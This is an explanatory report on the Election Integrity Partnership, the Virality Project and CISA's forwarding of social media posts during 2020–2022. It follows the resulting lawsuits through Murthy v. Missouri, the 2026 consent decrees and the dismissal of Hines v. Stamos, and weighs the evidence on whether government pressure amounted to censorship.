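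Facebook, Google, Twitter, TikTok, Reddit, Nextdoor, Discord and Pinterest had representatives with access to the ticket system. If a post appeared to break a company's published rules, an analyst or manager "tagged" the company, which made the ticket visible to its representative. They could then discuss it in the comments. If a post was in scope but broke no rule, the analysts were not supposed to tag the company.

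Outsiders could send in tips too. On 13 October, a civil society group reported well-meant but misleading voting advice that people were copying across Facebook. A junior analyst found the same text on other platforms and passed the ticket to a senior analyst, who tagged Facebook and Twitter. A manager added the Center for Internet Security, the DHS-funded non-profit that relayed reports from election officials, so that officials elsewhere would know about the claim. The partnership closed the ticket once the platforms replied.

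The partnership invited both national party committees to contribute. It says it wrote to the Republican National Committee on 28 July 2020 and got no answer, while the Democratic National Committee sent four reports, at least one of which led Facebook to suspend an advertisement. The invitation counts against the charge that the partnership shut Republicans out, but Weingarten found no tickets from right-leaning groups in the data he examined.

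A tip from the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, led to the Partnership's clearest success against a foreign operation. Members had received threatening emails made to look as if they came from the Proud Boys, a far-right group. The emails were connected to a video that seemed to show hackers forging ballots for Trump. Analysts found that the "election system" in the video was a virtual machine hosted in Moldova, and they sent their findings to CISA, which passed them to the FBI. Federal officials soon attributed the campaign to Iran, and prosecutors later charged two Iranians.

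### What the tickets contained and what the platforms did

The partnership processed 639 in-scope tickets between 3 September and 19 November 2020, 142 of them on election day. Fewer than 1 percent, or at most six, had any element of foreign interference. These figures depend partly on where the analysts looked. They concentrated on swing states, found Twitter and Facebook easier to search than Parler, a less moderated network, and could not cover languages that few Americans speak. The researchers wrote that the data necessarily reflect the biases of whoever could open a ticket. Still, senior analysts checked for foreign involvement and rarely found it.

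Of the 639 tickets, 363 tagged an outside organisation. Twitter received 220 and Facebook 158, with far fewer going to Google and TikTok. All four companies replied to at least three-quarters of the tickets they received.

On 7 December 2020 the researchers ran a program that visited the 4,832 web addresses listed in the tickets. (A later chapter of *The Long Fuse* gives 4,784.) The platforms had visibly acted on 35 percent of them, or about 1,700. They had labelled 21 percent and removed 13 percent, or roughly 630 addresses, and Twitter had hidden 1 percent behind a warning, which the researchers called a soft block. The platforms had taken no visible action on the other 65 percent.

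These figures could be too high or too low. The program could not tell whether a platform had removed a post or the user had deleted it. It also could not detect when a platform quietly showed a post to fewer people. And platforms would have taken some of the action anyway. In one case that DiResta cites from a court opinion, Facebook had labelled a post hours before the partnership reported it.

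DiResta also writes that the content taken down was almost entirely threats, phishing and fake official accounts. Platforms did remove such material at the highest rates. But in the partnership's own data, about half of the URLs with unfounded claims about rejected ballots were also gone, and those claims were about how the election was being run.

The share of tickets that came from government depends on what counts as government. Analysts at the four organisations opened 79 percent of the tickets themselves. The Center for Internet Security supplied 101 tickets, or 16 percent, most of which began with state or local election officials. The rest came from several groups, including one federal office, the State Department's Global Engagement Center. Weingarten reviewed nearly 400 tickets that Stanford had given to House investigators and reported that almost a quarter had come through the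 Center for Internet Security's election network. He may have been counting the same tickets against a smaller total, since a quarter of 400 is about 100.

His other findings are harder to dismiss. About 10 percent of the tickets in his sample showed signs of involvement by federal officials, and the share rose above 25 percent when he compared the tickets with documents from the states' lawsuit. Federal officials had also sent dozens of the same reports to the companies. One ticket was about a tweet in which President Trump discussed whether early voters could change their votes. Both the partnership and Scully reported it to Twitter. Twitter found no violation, and the partnership's analysts recorded that they had "heard back from Twitter through CISA".

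The University of Washington's centre had said that CISA "did not send content to the EIP to analyze". That may be literally true, because the officials' reports reached the partnership through the Center for Internet Security. But the same reports also went to CISA, which forwarded them to the same companies. A company that received both would have had good reason to see researchers and government as working together. This falls short of CISA directing the partnership, but the two were a good deal closer than the word "independent" suggests.

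### The 22 million tweets

The best-known number about the partnership came from a study its researchers did after the monitoring had ended, to find out which accounts had repeatedly spread false stories about the election. They grouped 181 tickets, covering the most widely shared or highest-priority cases, into 153 incidents. They then searched 859 million election-related tweets for anything connected with those incidents.

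The search brought in tweets in three ways:

- 5,888,771 were tweets named in the tickets, along with their retweets, quotations and replies.
- 1,094,115 more contained a web address from a ticket.
- 14,914,478 more matched keywords that the researchers had chosen for each incident.

The total is 21,897,364 tweets, more than two-thirds of which came from the keyword search. That search also collected tweets arguing against the rumours, and the researchers noted that many tweets from left-leaning accounts were attempts at correction. One incident, the false claim that Dominion voting machines had switched votes to Biden, accounts for over 7 million of the tweets.

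The partnership reported far fewer tweets. *Background on the SIO’s Projects on Social Media*, a March 2023 fact sheet from the Stanford Internet Observatory, puts the number at 2,890 separate tweet addresses that might have broken Twitter's rules. Acting against one popular tweet can affect thousands of retweets, so 2,890 understates the possible reach of those reports. But nothing in the data supports the idea that Twitter acted against 22 million tweets, or that the partnership asked it to.

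DiResta traces the misreading to Mike Benz, a former State Department official who began writing about the partnership in 2022. The news site Just the News also helped spread it. ADN America, summarising that coverage, wrote that the effort to censor had "impacted nearly 22 million tweets" and 4,800 URLs, with a 35 percent success rate. The 35 percent applied only to the URLs, but a reader could easily apply it to the tweets and conclude that platforms had suppressed more than 7 million of them.

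The claim changed as people repeated it. America First Legal, a conservative group that sued the researchers in 2023, announced that the researchers had "tracked" 22 million posts as misinformation. That is closer to the truth, but it ignores the tweets that were correcting the rumours. That December, the Senate Commerce Committee (2023) published a letter to CISA's director, Jen Easterly, that accused the partnership of coercing companies "to review millions of tweets".

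### Did the researchers ask for removals?

The Stanford Internet Observatory's fact sheet corrected the 22 million figure. It also said that the partnership told companies when posts broke their rules, but it wrongly added that the partnership "did not make recommendations to the platforms about what actions they should take". In November 2023 the House Judiciary Committee published ticket data along with a report on the partnership. Public quotes comments including "we recommend it be removed from your platforms" and a suggestion that Twitter stop one account from tweeting for 12 hours. Weingarten counted more than 100 uses of "recommend" or related words in his sample.

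Some of the tickets concerned posts that are hard to call false. After a report that Philadelphia had destroyed ballot envelopes, Ron Coleman, a conservative lawyer, wrote that this would make it hard to prove that Biden had received legitimate postal votes. He later posted that the destruction had probably not happened. The partnership also reported a tweet by Mollie Hemingway, the editor-in-chief of *The Federalist*, that linked to an opinion article calling for an investigation of voter fraud. Nearly half of the tickets for which analysts measured engagement had 1,001 interactions or fewer, so many of the posts in these tickets had hardly spread.

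Weingarten treats such cases as proof that the partnership targeted conservative speech. The researchers reply that false stories about the 2020 election spread mainly through accounts that supported Trump. Their Twitter study found that right-leaning accounts received 17.8 million retweets in the incidents, against 1.9 million for left-leaning ones. The partnership's analysts had chosen those incidents, which weakens the evidence. But Trump was telling his supporters that Democrats were stealing the election, so a neutral search would also have found most such claims on the right.

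The researchers' better defence is that the companies made their own decisions. Twitter refused to act on a tweet by the president that both the partnership and a federal official had reported, and platforms took no visible action on most of the reported web addresses. In July 2026 Doughty himself dismissed America First Legal's lawsuit, *Hines v. Stamos*, finding no evidence that either project had coerced a platform. When a private group makes a recommendation that a company feels free to ignore, that is ordinary speech. The harder problem was that CISA sometimes reported the same posts.

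### From elections to vaccines

According to the Virality Project's *Memes, Magnets, and Microchips* (2022), the partners noticed in December 2020, a month after the monitoring ended, that rumours about COVID-19 vaccines were spreading in the same ways as rumours about the vote. The four groups worked for about seven months with researchers at New York University and the National Conference on Citizenship, a non-profit that ran a tool for collecting misleading posts.

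The Virality Project used much the same method. Analysts again logged rumours as tickets, and according to Axios' *Influencers played outsized role in pushing anti-vax conspiracies* (2022), they grouped these by narrative and measured the engagement each one received. The article's examples included a tweet in which Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene linked the vaccine to the biblical "Mark of the Beast".

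The Observatory first took an interest in the pandemic because Chinese state media were playing down the outbreak. By 2021, only one of the Virality Project's eight listed monitoring teams covered foreign influence. The others followed groups such as American anti-vaccine activists, wellness influencers and political commentators on both sides. The researchers found propaganda from Russia, China and Iran, but its reach appeared far smaller than that of domestic sources.

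The Virality Project also defined its scope differently. It covered claims about the vaccines' safety, their efficacy and necessity, their development and distribution, and conspiracy theories. It left out masks, lockdowns and the severity of the virus. The election categories had defined harmful content, and the two that covered most cases required a claim to be false or misleading. A subject such as safety includes true claims as well as false ones. The researchers also had no equivalent of the official election calendar to check claims against, and they acknowledged that early in the pandemic it was often unclear what was true. Doctors who advised them passed on new findings during the project, including the link between some of the vaccines and rare cases of heart inflammation.

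The Virality Project reported less to companies than the Election Integrity Partnership had and briefed officials more. It sent 31 weekly briefings to 88 public health partners in 34 organisations, and its closest federal contacts were the Surgeon General's office and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Six companies took part in the ticket system, acknowledging reports and acting on them under their own rules. DiResta says the project sent them few tickets because it aimed to help health officials answer rumours. CISA was no longer the main government partner, though Weingarten reports that Stamos and others kept its officials informed and that current and former CISA interns worked on the project. In their final recommendations, the researchers proposed a permanent centre on misinformation inside CISA and wrote that the government's need to respond to harmful rumours went beyond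 COVID-19.

### True accounts of side effects

On 17 March 2021 Jack Cable of Stanford emailed Twitter and other platforms to ask "what content would be most helpful" for the project to send them, according to Racket News' *FOIA Exclusive*. Matt Taibbi, the journalist who runs Racket News and had access to Twitter's internal emails, reported that the types of content the project offered included true stories of vaccine side effects. Critics regard this as the strongest evidence against the project, because describing a real reaction to a vaccine is not misinformation.

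The Stanford Internet Observatory agreed the project had identified several categories of claims about vaccines and asked the companies which ones interested them. But it denied asking any platform to remove posts about side effects, and said critics had distorted the emails. DiResta accuses Taibbi of cutting emails in half. Asking a company whether it wants to hear about a type of post is different from asking it to remove such posts, though a company could reasonably take the offer as a hint that the posts were a problem.

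The project did watch such posts. In slides for a medical forum, DiResta (2022) listed first-person videos of adverse reactions among the narratives that cast vaccination as dangerous, along with the false claim that the vaccines alter DNA. A June 2021 briefing (Virality Project, 2021) led with American football player Cole Beasley's statement about his decision not to be vaccinated, and also covered a congressman's use of a Cleveland Clinic study. Health officials had an obvious reason to want to know about both, since either could influence people's decisions. But Beasley was explaining a choice about his own body, and the project reported his statement to government officials in a bulletin about "mis- and disinformation".

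The evidence that any of this led to suppression is much weaker. Public health agencies could use the briefings to answer rumours without involving a platform, and a group of doctors did base some of its messages on them. House investigators examined thousands of documents from the two projects and other sources. According to DiResta, in *The Many Lies of Andrew Lowenthal*, their final report cited only a handful of tweets about vaccines, most of which Twitter had labelled and left up.

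## What did the courts decide?

Missouri and Louisiana sued the federal government on 5 May 2022, within weeks of CISA's decision to stop forwarding posts to social media companies. The litigation ran until 2026. Some judges condemned CISA's conduct, but no ruling on its legality still stands.

### The case against the agencies

Five people joined the states' lawsuit that August, according to the Supreme Court's decision in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Jay Bhattacharya, Martin Kulldorff and Aaron Kheriaty were doctors who had questioned lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Jim Hoft owned The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing news site, and Jill Hines ran a Louisiana group that campaigned against mask and vaccine mandates. All five said that federal officials had caused platforms to remove their posts or show them to fewer people.

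Platforms may lawfully remove posts by their own choice, so the plaintiffs had to show that the platforms' decisions legally counted as the government's. Courts treat a company's decision as the government's when officials have coerced or "significantly encouraged" it. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana, defined coercion as implying that punishment would follow a refusal, and significant encouragement as "active, meaningful control" over the decision.

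Judge Terry Doughty, a Trump appointee in Louisiana, allowed wide discovery, in which the parties to a lawsuit hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Scully testified as part of this process. On 4 July 2023 Doughty ruled that officials at the White House, the Surgeon General's office, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the FBI and CISA had probably coerced or significantly encouraged the platforms. He wrote that, if the allegations were true, the case arguably involved "the most massive attack against free speech in United States' history".

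His preliminary injunction, a temporary order meant to last until trial, barred those agencies from urging platforms in any way to remove protected speech. It also barred them from working with the Election Integrity Partnership or the Virality Project for that purpose. Doughty made exceptions for crime, threats to national security, foreign attempts to influence elections, and posts intended to mislead voters about how to vote. CISA could therefore have kept reporting posts that deliberately gave a false polling date, but not posts claiming that officials had rigged the count.

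### The Fifth Circuit's two opinions

In September 2023 three Fifth Circuit judges struck out nine of the injunction's ten prohibitions. They objected to the prohibition about the research groups partly because those groups were not parties to the case and had free speech rights of their own. The judges rewrote the tenth prohibition so that officials could not "coerce or significantly encourage" platforms to suppress protected speech. They left CISA out of the injunction because they thought it had tried to persuade the platforms, and that the plaintiffs had not shown that it made any threats.

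The plaintiffs asked the judges to reconsider. On 3 October, the judges put CISA back under the injunction in a new opinion based on the same evidence. They now held that CISA had significantly encouraged the platforms' decisions, though it had not coerced them.

The judges gave two reasons for faulting CISA. They wrote that it had worked with the FBI to push companies towards stricter rules, especially on hacked material, and that CISA officials had told companies whether the posts the officials forwarded were true or false, so that the companies were acting on CISA's judgment. Techdirt, a technology news site hostile to the lawsuit, was therefore unfair to complain that the court never explained what CISA had done wrong.

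Both reasons are open to doubt. Scully did not recall anyone at CISA asking for rule changes, and CISA told companies in its standard disclaimer that it made no recommendation. But the judges had a point about truth and falsity, because few companies would feel able to contradict a federal election security agency on whether a claim about voting was accurate.

### When does a request become coercion?

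Two other cases are useful comparisons for CISA's conduct. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, the gun-rights group sued Maria Vullo, New York's former chief insurance regulator. It alleged that after a 2018 school shooting in Florida, she told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. On 30 May 2024, the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the claim to proceed.

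The test in *Vullo* is whether a reasonable person, looking at the whole context, would take the official's conduct as a threat of government action intended to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts consider four factors: the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. An official does not break the rule by criticising a speaker, even harshly, or by trying to persuade others to shun the speaker.

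The coercion case against CISA is weak by that standard. The agency did not regulate social media companies, its disclaimer ruled out retaliation, and Twitter had felt free to turn down a report. The plaintiffs' best argument would have been that CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security and that the same disclaimer mentioned law enforcement. Neither Fifth Circuit opinion found that this amounted to coercion.

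The closest appeals court decision on reporting individual posts is *O'Handley v. Weber*, decided in March 2023 by the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states. Rogan O'Handley, a conservative commentator, had tweeted after the 2020 election that fraud was rampant and that California should audit every ballot. An election office under California's secretary of state reported the tweet through a portal Twitter had set up for such reports. Twitter labelled the tweet as disputed and suspended his account after later posts.

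Unlike most people in his position, O'Handley had a record showing that the state office reported his tweet and that Twitter then acted. The judges agreed that he had the right to sue the secretary of state, but ruled against him because the office had made a request without a threat and Twitter was free to refuse. Twitter had gone along with the great majority of the office's reports, but this did not change the outcome, since a company can agree with officials without being afraid of them.

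CISA had a better defence than California in one respect, because it passed on other people's reports while the California office gave its own opinion of the tweet. But the Fifth Circuit decided that CISA did more than pass on messages, so two appeals courts reached opposite results on similar conduct within seven months.

### The Supreme Court's reasoning on standing

The Supreme Court suspended the injunction in October 2023 and agreed to hear the case. On 26 June 2024 it reversed the Fifth Circuit 6–3. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion dealt only with standing, the requirement that a plaintiff show an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. Because no plaintiff met this requirement, the Court could not decide whether anyone had violated the First Amendment. Barrett also declined to say whether the Fifth Circuit had used the right test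 for coercion and encouragement.

The plaintiffs' difficulty began with the order they sought, which would have bound officials rather than Facebook or Twitter. Their injury therefore depended on companies that made their own decisions and were not in court. They also wanted protection from future restrictions, so past ones mattered only as evidence of what was likely to happen next. They had to show a real likelihood that some platform would soon restrict one of them because one of the named agencies had pressed it to.

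A past restriction could help a plaintiff only if an agency had pressed a platform about a topic and the same platform had later restricted the plaintiff's posts on that topic. Even then, the platform might have acted for its own reasons. Facebook had been checking and demoting misleading election claims since 2016, and it expanded its COVID-19 rules in early February 2021, before the Biden White House got in touch. Companies also told White House officials several times that posts the officials had complained about broke no rule.

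Barrett accepted that the government "played a role in at least some" of the platforms' decisions, but neither lower court had linked any specific decision to a specific official. The Fifth Circuit had reasoned that years of pressure must have contributed to every decision, and Barrett rejected that reasoning as far too broad.

She then went through the plaintiffs one at a time. Platforms had first restricted all three doctors in 2020, before the White House and the CDC began talking to those platforms. Some of Kulldorff's complaints concerned LinkedIn, and the plaintiffs had no evidence that the White House ever contacted it. The states relied on a Louisiana legislator's post about vaccines for children, but they never said when Facebook restricted the post, so it was unclear whether the CDC's advice to Facebook came first.

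Hoft was the only plaintiff who wanted to post about elections, so the case against CISA and the FBI depended on him. He argued that the FBI's warnings about hacked material had led Twitter to censor a post about Hunter Biden. But Twitter had acted under its rule against sharing intimate images without consent, and Hoft's brother, not Hoft, had posted the tweet. Against CISA, Hoft had a spreadsheet showing that the Election Integrity Partnership had reported an unidentified Gateway Pundit article to Twitter. It did not show what Twitter did about the article.

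Hoft's claim would probably have failed even with stronger evidence about past events, because an injunction could not protect him from a practice that had ended. CISA had stopped switchboarding, and the government told the justices that it would not start again for the 2024 election.

Hines came closest to linking Facebook's restrictions to government contact with the company. In May 2022 Facebook restricted her account over an article about heart inflammation in vaccinated teenagers, just over a year after the CDC warned the company about unsubstantiated claims of side effects. Barrett acknowledged that this link might be viable. But Facebook had started limiting Hines's pages in October 2020, before most of its contact with the CDC and all of its contact with the White House. By the time she sued, the White House had almost stopped writing to Facebook about COVID-19.

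Barrett also held that an injunction would probably achieve nothing. Even if Facebook had adopted a rule under White House pressure and still enforced it, ordering officials to stop a campaign they had already abandoned would not remove the rule, because Facebook would be free to keep or drop it.

The plaintiffs also argued that everyone who uses social media has a right to hear what others would have said. The majority thought this would let any user sue over anyone else's censorship. A listener needs a definite connection to the speaker, like the one professors have to a foreign lecturer they invited and the government then kept out of the country.

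### The lower court's errors of fact

In a footnote to her opinion, Barrett wrote that many of Doughty's findings appear to be "clearly erroneous". For example, Doughty had written that Twitter set up a faster process for censorship requests after the White House bombarded it with them. The documents he cited were about an account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter. A White House official had asked Twitter to remove it, and Twitter told him about a portal for reporting similar problems.

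Doughty had also found that censorship rose when the defendants called for it, but some of the calls came from members of Congress, who were not defendants. He wrote that Facebook had agreed to censor posts that broke none of its rules. Facebook had actually said that some posts did not qualify for removal but did qualify for milder treatment, such as being shown to fewer people.

The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Plaintiffs Lack Standing to Sue Over Government Jawboning*, attributes the decision mainly to a lack of evidence. He writes that the complaint recounted many conversations and left the judges to recognise "the censorship vibes". This explains much of the decision. Hines, for example, had not dated some of the fact-checks she complained of, although dates might have strengthened her claim. But even careful pleading could not have shown that CISA was about to resume a programme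 it had closed.

### Justice Alito's dissent

Samuel Alito (2024), in *Murthy Dissent*, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, argued that only one plaintiff needed standing and that Hines had it. He discussed only Hines, Facebook, the White House and the Surgeon General's office, leaving out CISA, the FBI and the CDC.

His account of 2021 is the strongest evidence of coercion in the case. In March Andy Slavitt, a White House adviser on COVID-19, told Facebook that officials were "considering our options on what to do about it". In April Rob Flaherty, the White House director of digital strategy, complained about a Tucker Carlson video that Facebook had declined to remove, writing, "Last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection." In May the press secretary, asked about Facebook, called on platforms to stop amplifying untrustworthy content and mentioned the president's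 support for antitrust enforcement. In July Biden said that platforms were "killing people". His communications director then said that the White House was reviewing Section 230, the law that protects platforms from lawsuits over what users post.

Facebook asked how it could "get back to a good place" with the White House, and it tightened its rules within weeks. A Facebook executive later said the company had removed posts suggesting that the virus had leaked from a laboratory because it was "under pressure from the administration and others to do more".

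On standing, Alito relied on a 2019 census case. The Supreme Court had let New York sue over a citizenship question because some immigrants would predictably not answer the form, although each household would make its own decision. Alito thought it just as predictable that Facebook would give in to officials who could damage its business. Barrett replied that a trial court in the census case had found that the question itself drove the lower response rates, whereas Facebook had been restricting Hines before the White House said anything.

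Alito and Barrett also disagreed about how much work judges should do for a plaintiff. Alito connected Hines's lost audience to rules that Facebook had changed under pressure. Barrett objected that Hines had not made several of these connections herself, and that judges should not search a 26,000-page record for her. Alito answered that courts have their own duty to check whether a plaintiff has standing.

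Alito called the officials' conduct more subtle than the conduct in *Vullo* but "no less coercive". He warned that future officials would learn that a campaign carried out "with enough sophistication" might escape review. The facts he cited meet several parts of the *Vullo* test, since the White House had power over matters Facebook cared about, officials mentioned consequences, and Facebook acted as if it were worried. They do not support the case against CISA, and none of the three dissenters defended the Fifth Circuit's ruling against the agency.

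The Court ruled only that these plaintiffs could not obtain this injunction, but some reactions went well beyond that. Bhattacharya told the Daily Citizen, in *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to Government-Backed Social Media Censorship*, that the Court had ruled that the administration could coerce companies to censor people. Sperry (2024) was more accurate in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?*, writing that challenging "backdoor censorship" had become a lot harder.

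### The consent decree of March 2026

The Supreme Court reversed the injunction but did not end the lawsuit, and Michigan Public (2024) reported that Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, promised to seek more evidence. In November 2024 Doughty allowed further discovery on standing. Two months later Donald Trump returned to office and signed an executive order declaring that the previous administration had "trampled free speech rights" by pressing companies to censor. Two of the plaintiffs joined the government they were suing and withdrew from the case. Bhattacharya became director of the National Institutes of Health, and Kulldorff took a post in the Department of Health and Human Services. John Sauer, who had questioned Scully for Missouri, became the federal government's Solicitor General.

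On 23 March 2026 the remaining parties signed a consent decree, a settlement that a court enters as an enforceable order without deciding who was right. The terms of the *Consent Decree* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana) are much narrower than its introduction, which quotes Trump's order at length.

The main prohibition applies to the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA. They may not threaten social media companies with legal, regulatory or economic punishment to make them suppress protected speech, and they may not "unilaterally direct or veto" moderation decisions. The prohibition does not cover the White House or the FBI, although the Fifth Circuit had found that both probably coerced the platforms and had found no coercion by CISA or the CDC.

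The next paragraph still allows most ordinary contact. Agencies may give companies information that the companies "are free to use as they wish", and officials may say that a post is false as long as they attach no threat. CISA's switchboarding emails, which included a disclaimer, would probably have been allowed. The parties also dropped the phrase "significantly encourage", the only ground on which the Fifth Circuit had ruled against CISA.

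The decree counts only Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube as social media companies, so an official could threaten TikTok or Reddit without breaching it. It protects only the plaintiffs' own posts. Missouri and Louisiana count as plaintiffs only through their state agencies and officials acting in their official roles, so the decree does not protect ordinary residents of either state. The plaintiffs must give the agencies bound by the decree a list of their accounts.

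The decree lasts ten years, and only the parties can enforce it. A plaintiff who suspects a breach must first notify the agency and give it at least fifteen business days to investigate. If that fails, the court may order the agency to remove or retract the offending statement and may declare it void. The decree does not let the court award money or make a platform restore a post.

Under its own terms, the agreement is not evidence or an admission on any question of law or fact. The parties also agreed that calling speech "misinformation", "disinformation" or "malinformation" does not remove its constitutional protection, which was already the law after *Alvarez*. The government kept its authority to investigate crime and threats to national security. It promised that if the plaintiffs asked for legal fees, it would not dispute that they had prevailed. In return, the plaintiffs gave up every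 claim arising from these events, including claims against former officials personally, and so lost their own chance of a ruling on whether those officials had broken the law.

### The Daily Wire decree

A month later the Justice Department settled *The Daily Wire v. State Department* on broader terms. The conservative news outlets The Daily Wire and The Federalist had sued with Texas over the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which had since closed. The Center had supported two organisations, NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, that also rated American news outlets for reliability. Both organisations had rated the two outlets poorly, which the outlets said cost them advertising and readers.

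The government had supported the two organisations' work on foreign disinformation, while the plaintiffs objected to the organisations' ratings of American media. The Global Disinformation Index, for example, had won a $100,000 award in a State Department technology competition. The plaintiffs accepted NewsGuard's statement that no State Department money had paid for its ratings, but argued that the government had promoted the company and its ratings. Their case survived a motion to dismiss, and they settled before a judge decided whether government support had caused their losses.

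*What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish* (DiResta, 2026) sets out the terms of the Daily Wire decree. The State Department may not use, fund, recommend or help to develop tools meant to suppress, demonetise or "fact-check" the protected speech of Americans or American media. This covers all Americans' speech, while the Murthy decree covers the posts of a few named plaintiffs. The department must train staff in 2030 and 2035, send the outlets a compliance letter every year until the decree expires in January 2036, and try to remove certain old material from the internet. The outlets can trigger an investigation and ask for documents before going back to court.

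The decree leaves the department's foreign work largely unrestricted. The department may still build tools against foreign threats and work with other governments on them. It may also write internal assessments that incidentally touch on American speech. Of this report's four dimensions, the decree restricts whose activity the department may act against and with which partners.

### Victory, or a defendant who wanted to lose?

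Both the plaintiffs and the government claimed victory. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, which represented Hines and Kheriaty, spoke of a "fatal blow" to the "censorship industrial complex". The Daily Wire said that the State Department had submitted to ten years of the outlet's oversight. The Justice Department (2026) quoted Attorney General Pamela Bondi as saying that the Biden administration had "coerced social media companies". The department cited Doughty's finding that officials had probably caused some of the restrictions, but did not mention that the Supreme Court had reversed the injunction based on that finding.

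DiResta argues that neither decree proves anything about the past because the party defending the case "wanted to lose". Settlements normally reflect the risks each side sees in going to trial, but here, she writes, the new administration shared the plaintiffs' story and used the decrees to put it into an official document. She points to Missouri's attorney general, who announced that the decree acknowledged the Biden administration's censorship of posts about COVID-19, Hunter Biden's laptop and the 2020 election. The relevant passage only reports what the plaintiffs alleged, and two of the three subjects date from before Biden took office.

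DiResta was a defendant in a related lawsuit and has an obvious interest in the matter, but the text of the decree supports her main point. She overstates her case when she says it forbids conduct that the Supreme Court had held the plaintiffs could not prove. The Court held that they had not linked their own injuries to the agencies, and it left open whether officials had made threats.

The plaintiffs can fairly answer that the decree will bind future administrations, including any that would have fought the case. That is a real gain, but only for a few people. The decree's narrowness also suggests that the Justice Department was keeping some freedom for the government. An administration that wanted only to lose could have accepted the Fifth Circuit's wording, which protected every user and covered the White House. Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, criticised the decree on civil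 liberties grounds because it does so little about current pressure on companies.

### The lawsuit against the researchers

Hines and Hoft had also sued the people behind the Election Integrity Partnership and the Virality Project. America First Legal represented the plaintiffs, and Doughty was again the judge. They claimed that the researchers had conspired with the government to censor them, and sought damages for a class they estimated at millions of people. In December 2024 Doughty allowed discovery on whether the plaintiffs had standing. This gave them the projects' own files, which are better evidence of who reported what than the spreadsheet in the earlier case.

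The files contained one ticket about Hines. According to DiResta, an outside tip to the Election Integrity Partnership had listed several pages, and the analyst who checked her page marked the ticket out of scope because it had no election content. The files did not show anyone reporting a post by Hines to a platform. Hines testified that Facebook's notice to her had given its reason for acting. Doughty dismissed her argument about suspicious timing as "a final Hail Mary".

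He compared her position with O'Handley's. California had flagged O'Handley's tweet to Twitter, but "no one placed anything on Facebook's radar" about Hines, he wrote, as quoted in Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed*.

Hoft had more evidence. Nineteen tickets from the two projects involved The Gateway Pundit, and in some of them the researchers recommended that platforms remove posts. Companies replied that they were reviewing a post, that it broke no rule, or that they had "actioned" it. The tickets did not show that a company had acted because of a report. The files also contained no message to Twitter about Hoft in the period before it suspended him in February 2021.

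On 1 July 2026 Doughty dismissed the case for lack of standing, agreeing that discovery had confirmed "the absence of any factual basis" for the charge of coercion. The finding on Hines is about as conclusive as such findings get. The finding on Hoft is less conclusive, because a report that a company "actioned" may well have influenced the company, and the court ruled that Hoft had not proved it did.

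Doughty first dismissed the case "with prejudice", which would have prevented the plaintiffs from suing again on the same claims, but he soon issued a second order making the dismissal "without prejudice". Techdirt notes that he gave no explanation and worries that the case may return. There is an ordinary reason for the change: a judge who finds no standing has no power to decide the claim for good. The plaintiffs could refile, but they would need new evidence.

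Stanford spent millions of dollars defending itself in court and shut down the Stanford Internet Observatory, and DiResta lost her job there.

### Why CISA's conduct remains undecided

Doughty ruled against CISA in July 2023. The Fifth Circuit ruled in CISA's favor in September and against it in October, and the Supreme Court set aside the October ruling without discussing whether it was correct. The settlement then ended the case, leaving no surviving judgment that either approved switchboarding or found it to be censorship.

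Almost anyone whose post CISA forwarded would have faced much the same obstacle, because they would not normally have known it had been forwarded. Platforms tell users which rule they broke but seldom who complained, and a plaintiff usually sees the government's and company's emails about the post only after a judge has let the case go forward. In another lawsuit over COVID-19 posts, *Dressen v. Flaherty*, the judge dismissed the claims against Stanford because the complaint contained no substantive allegations connecting Stanford's researchers to the plaintiffs' losses, according to Goldman's *COVID Jawboning Lawsuit Dismissed (For Now)*. The claims against the government failed because the plaintiffs had not shown that coercion was likely to happen again.

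Barrett noted that plaintiffs would not need to prove future harm if they sought money for past injuries. Such suits are nearly impossible against federal officials. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let people sue federal officers for damages for retaliating against someone's speech. Federal law does allow people to sue state officials like Vullo for damages, but the appeals court in New York held in 2025 that she was immune because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

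A person whose tweet CISA forwarded in the autumn of 2020 would therefore have had to discover CISA's email, show that Twitter acted because of it, and ask for an injunction before the programme ended in the spring of 2022. Scully did not describe the programme under oath until January 2023.

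## Why did the monitoring widen?

No court made a final ruling on whether CISA broke the law, but the record is good enough to show how its work changed. The four dimensions of scope did not change together, and one later narrowed again, so a cause that explains one dimension may explain little about the others.

### How far each dimension moved

The evidence is strongest on whose activity the government watched. Scully testified that his team forwarded posts without checking where they came from, and neither side denies that Americans had written many of them. Officials continued to describe the work as focused on foreign activity. Secretary Mayorkas told a House hearing in July 2023 that CISA identified the tactics hostile states use to weaponise disinformation. The House Judiciary Committee (2023) wrote to him that CISA had flagged posts indiscriminately, and cited the district court's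 finding that the agency never worked out what percentage was foreign. The remaining disagreement is over the task force's purpose.

CISA's public material clearly spread from elections to COVID-19 and 5G. The journalist Benjamin Weingarten, in a statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, adds the war in Ukraine and a joint initiative with the Treasury on false claims about financial services. There is good evidence that CISA acted against posts about elections, but not about other subjects. Critics often assume that it did so on every subject it published or planned something about.

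CISA's handling of suspect posts widened early and then narrowed. The agency began notifying platforms about them in 2018 and stopped forwarding them in 2022. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, CISA had also tried to build something larger, paying Limbik and another contractor for pilot portals to monitor online narratives, but none got past the test stage.

How active CISA was is disputed. Its disclaimer told companies that the reports it forwarded came from others. Weingarten says a 2020 CISA tracking spreadsheet suggests that CISA staff and DHS intelligence officials originated some of them, which would make the disclaimer wrong for those reports. CISA has denied the broader charge of censorship, and The Daily Signal quoted it as saying that it "does not and has never censored speech or facilitated censorship". Part of the dispute is over what counts as censorship. Weingarten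 includes warning labels, while CISA's disclaimer refers only to removing or editing posts.

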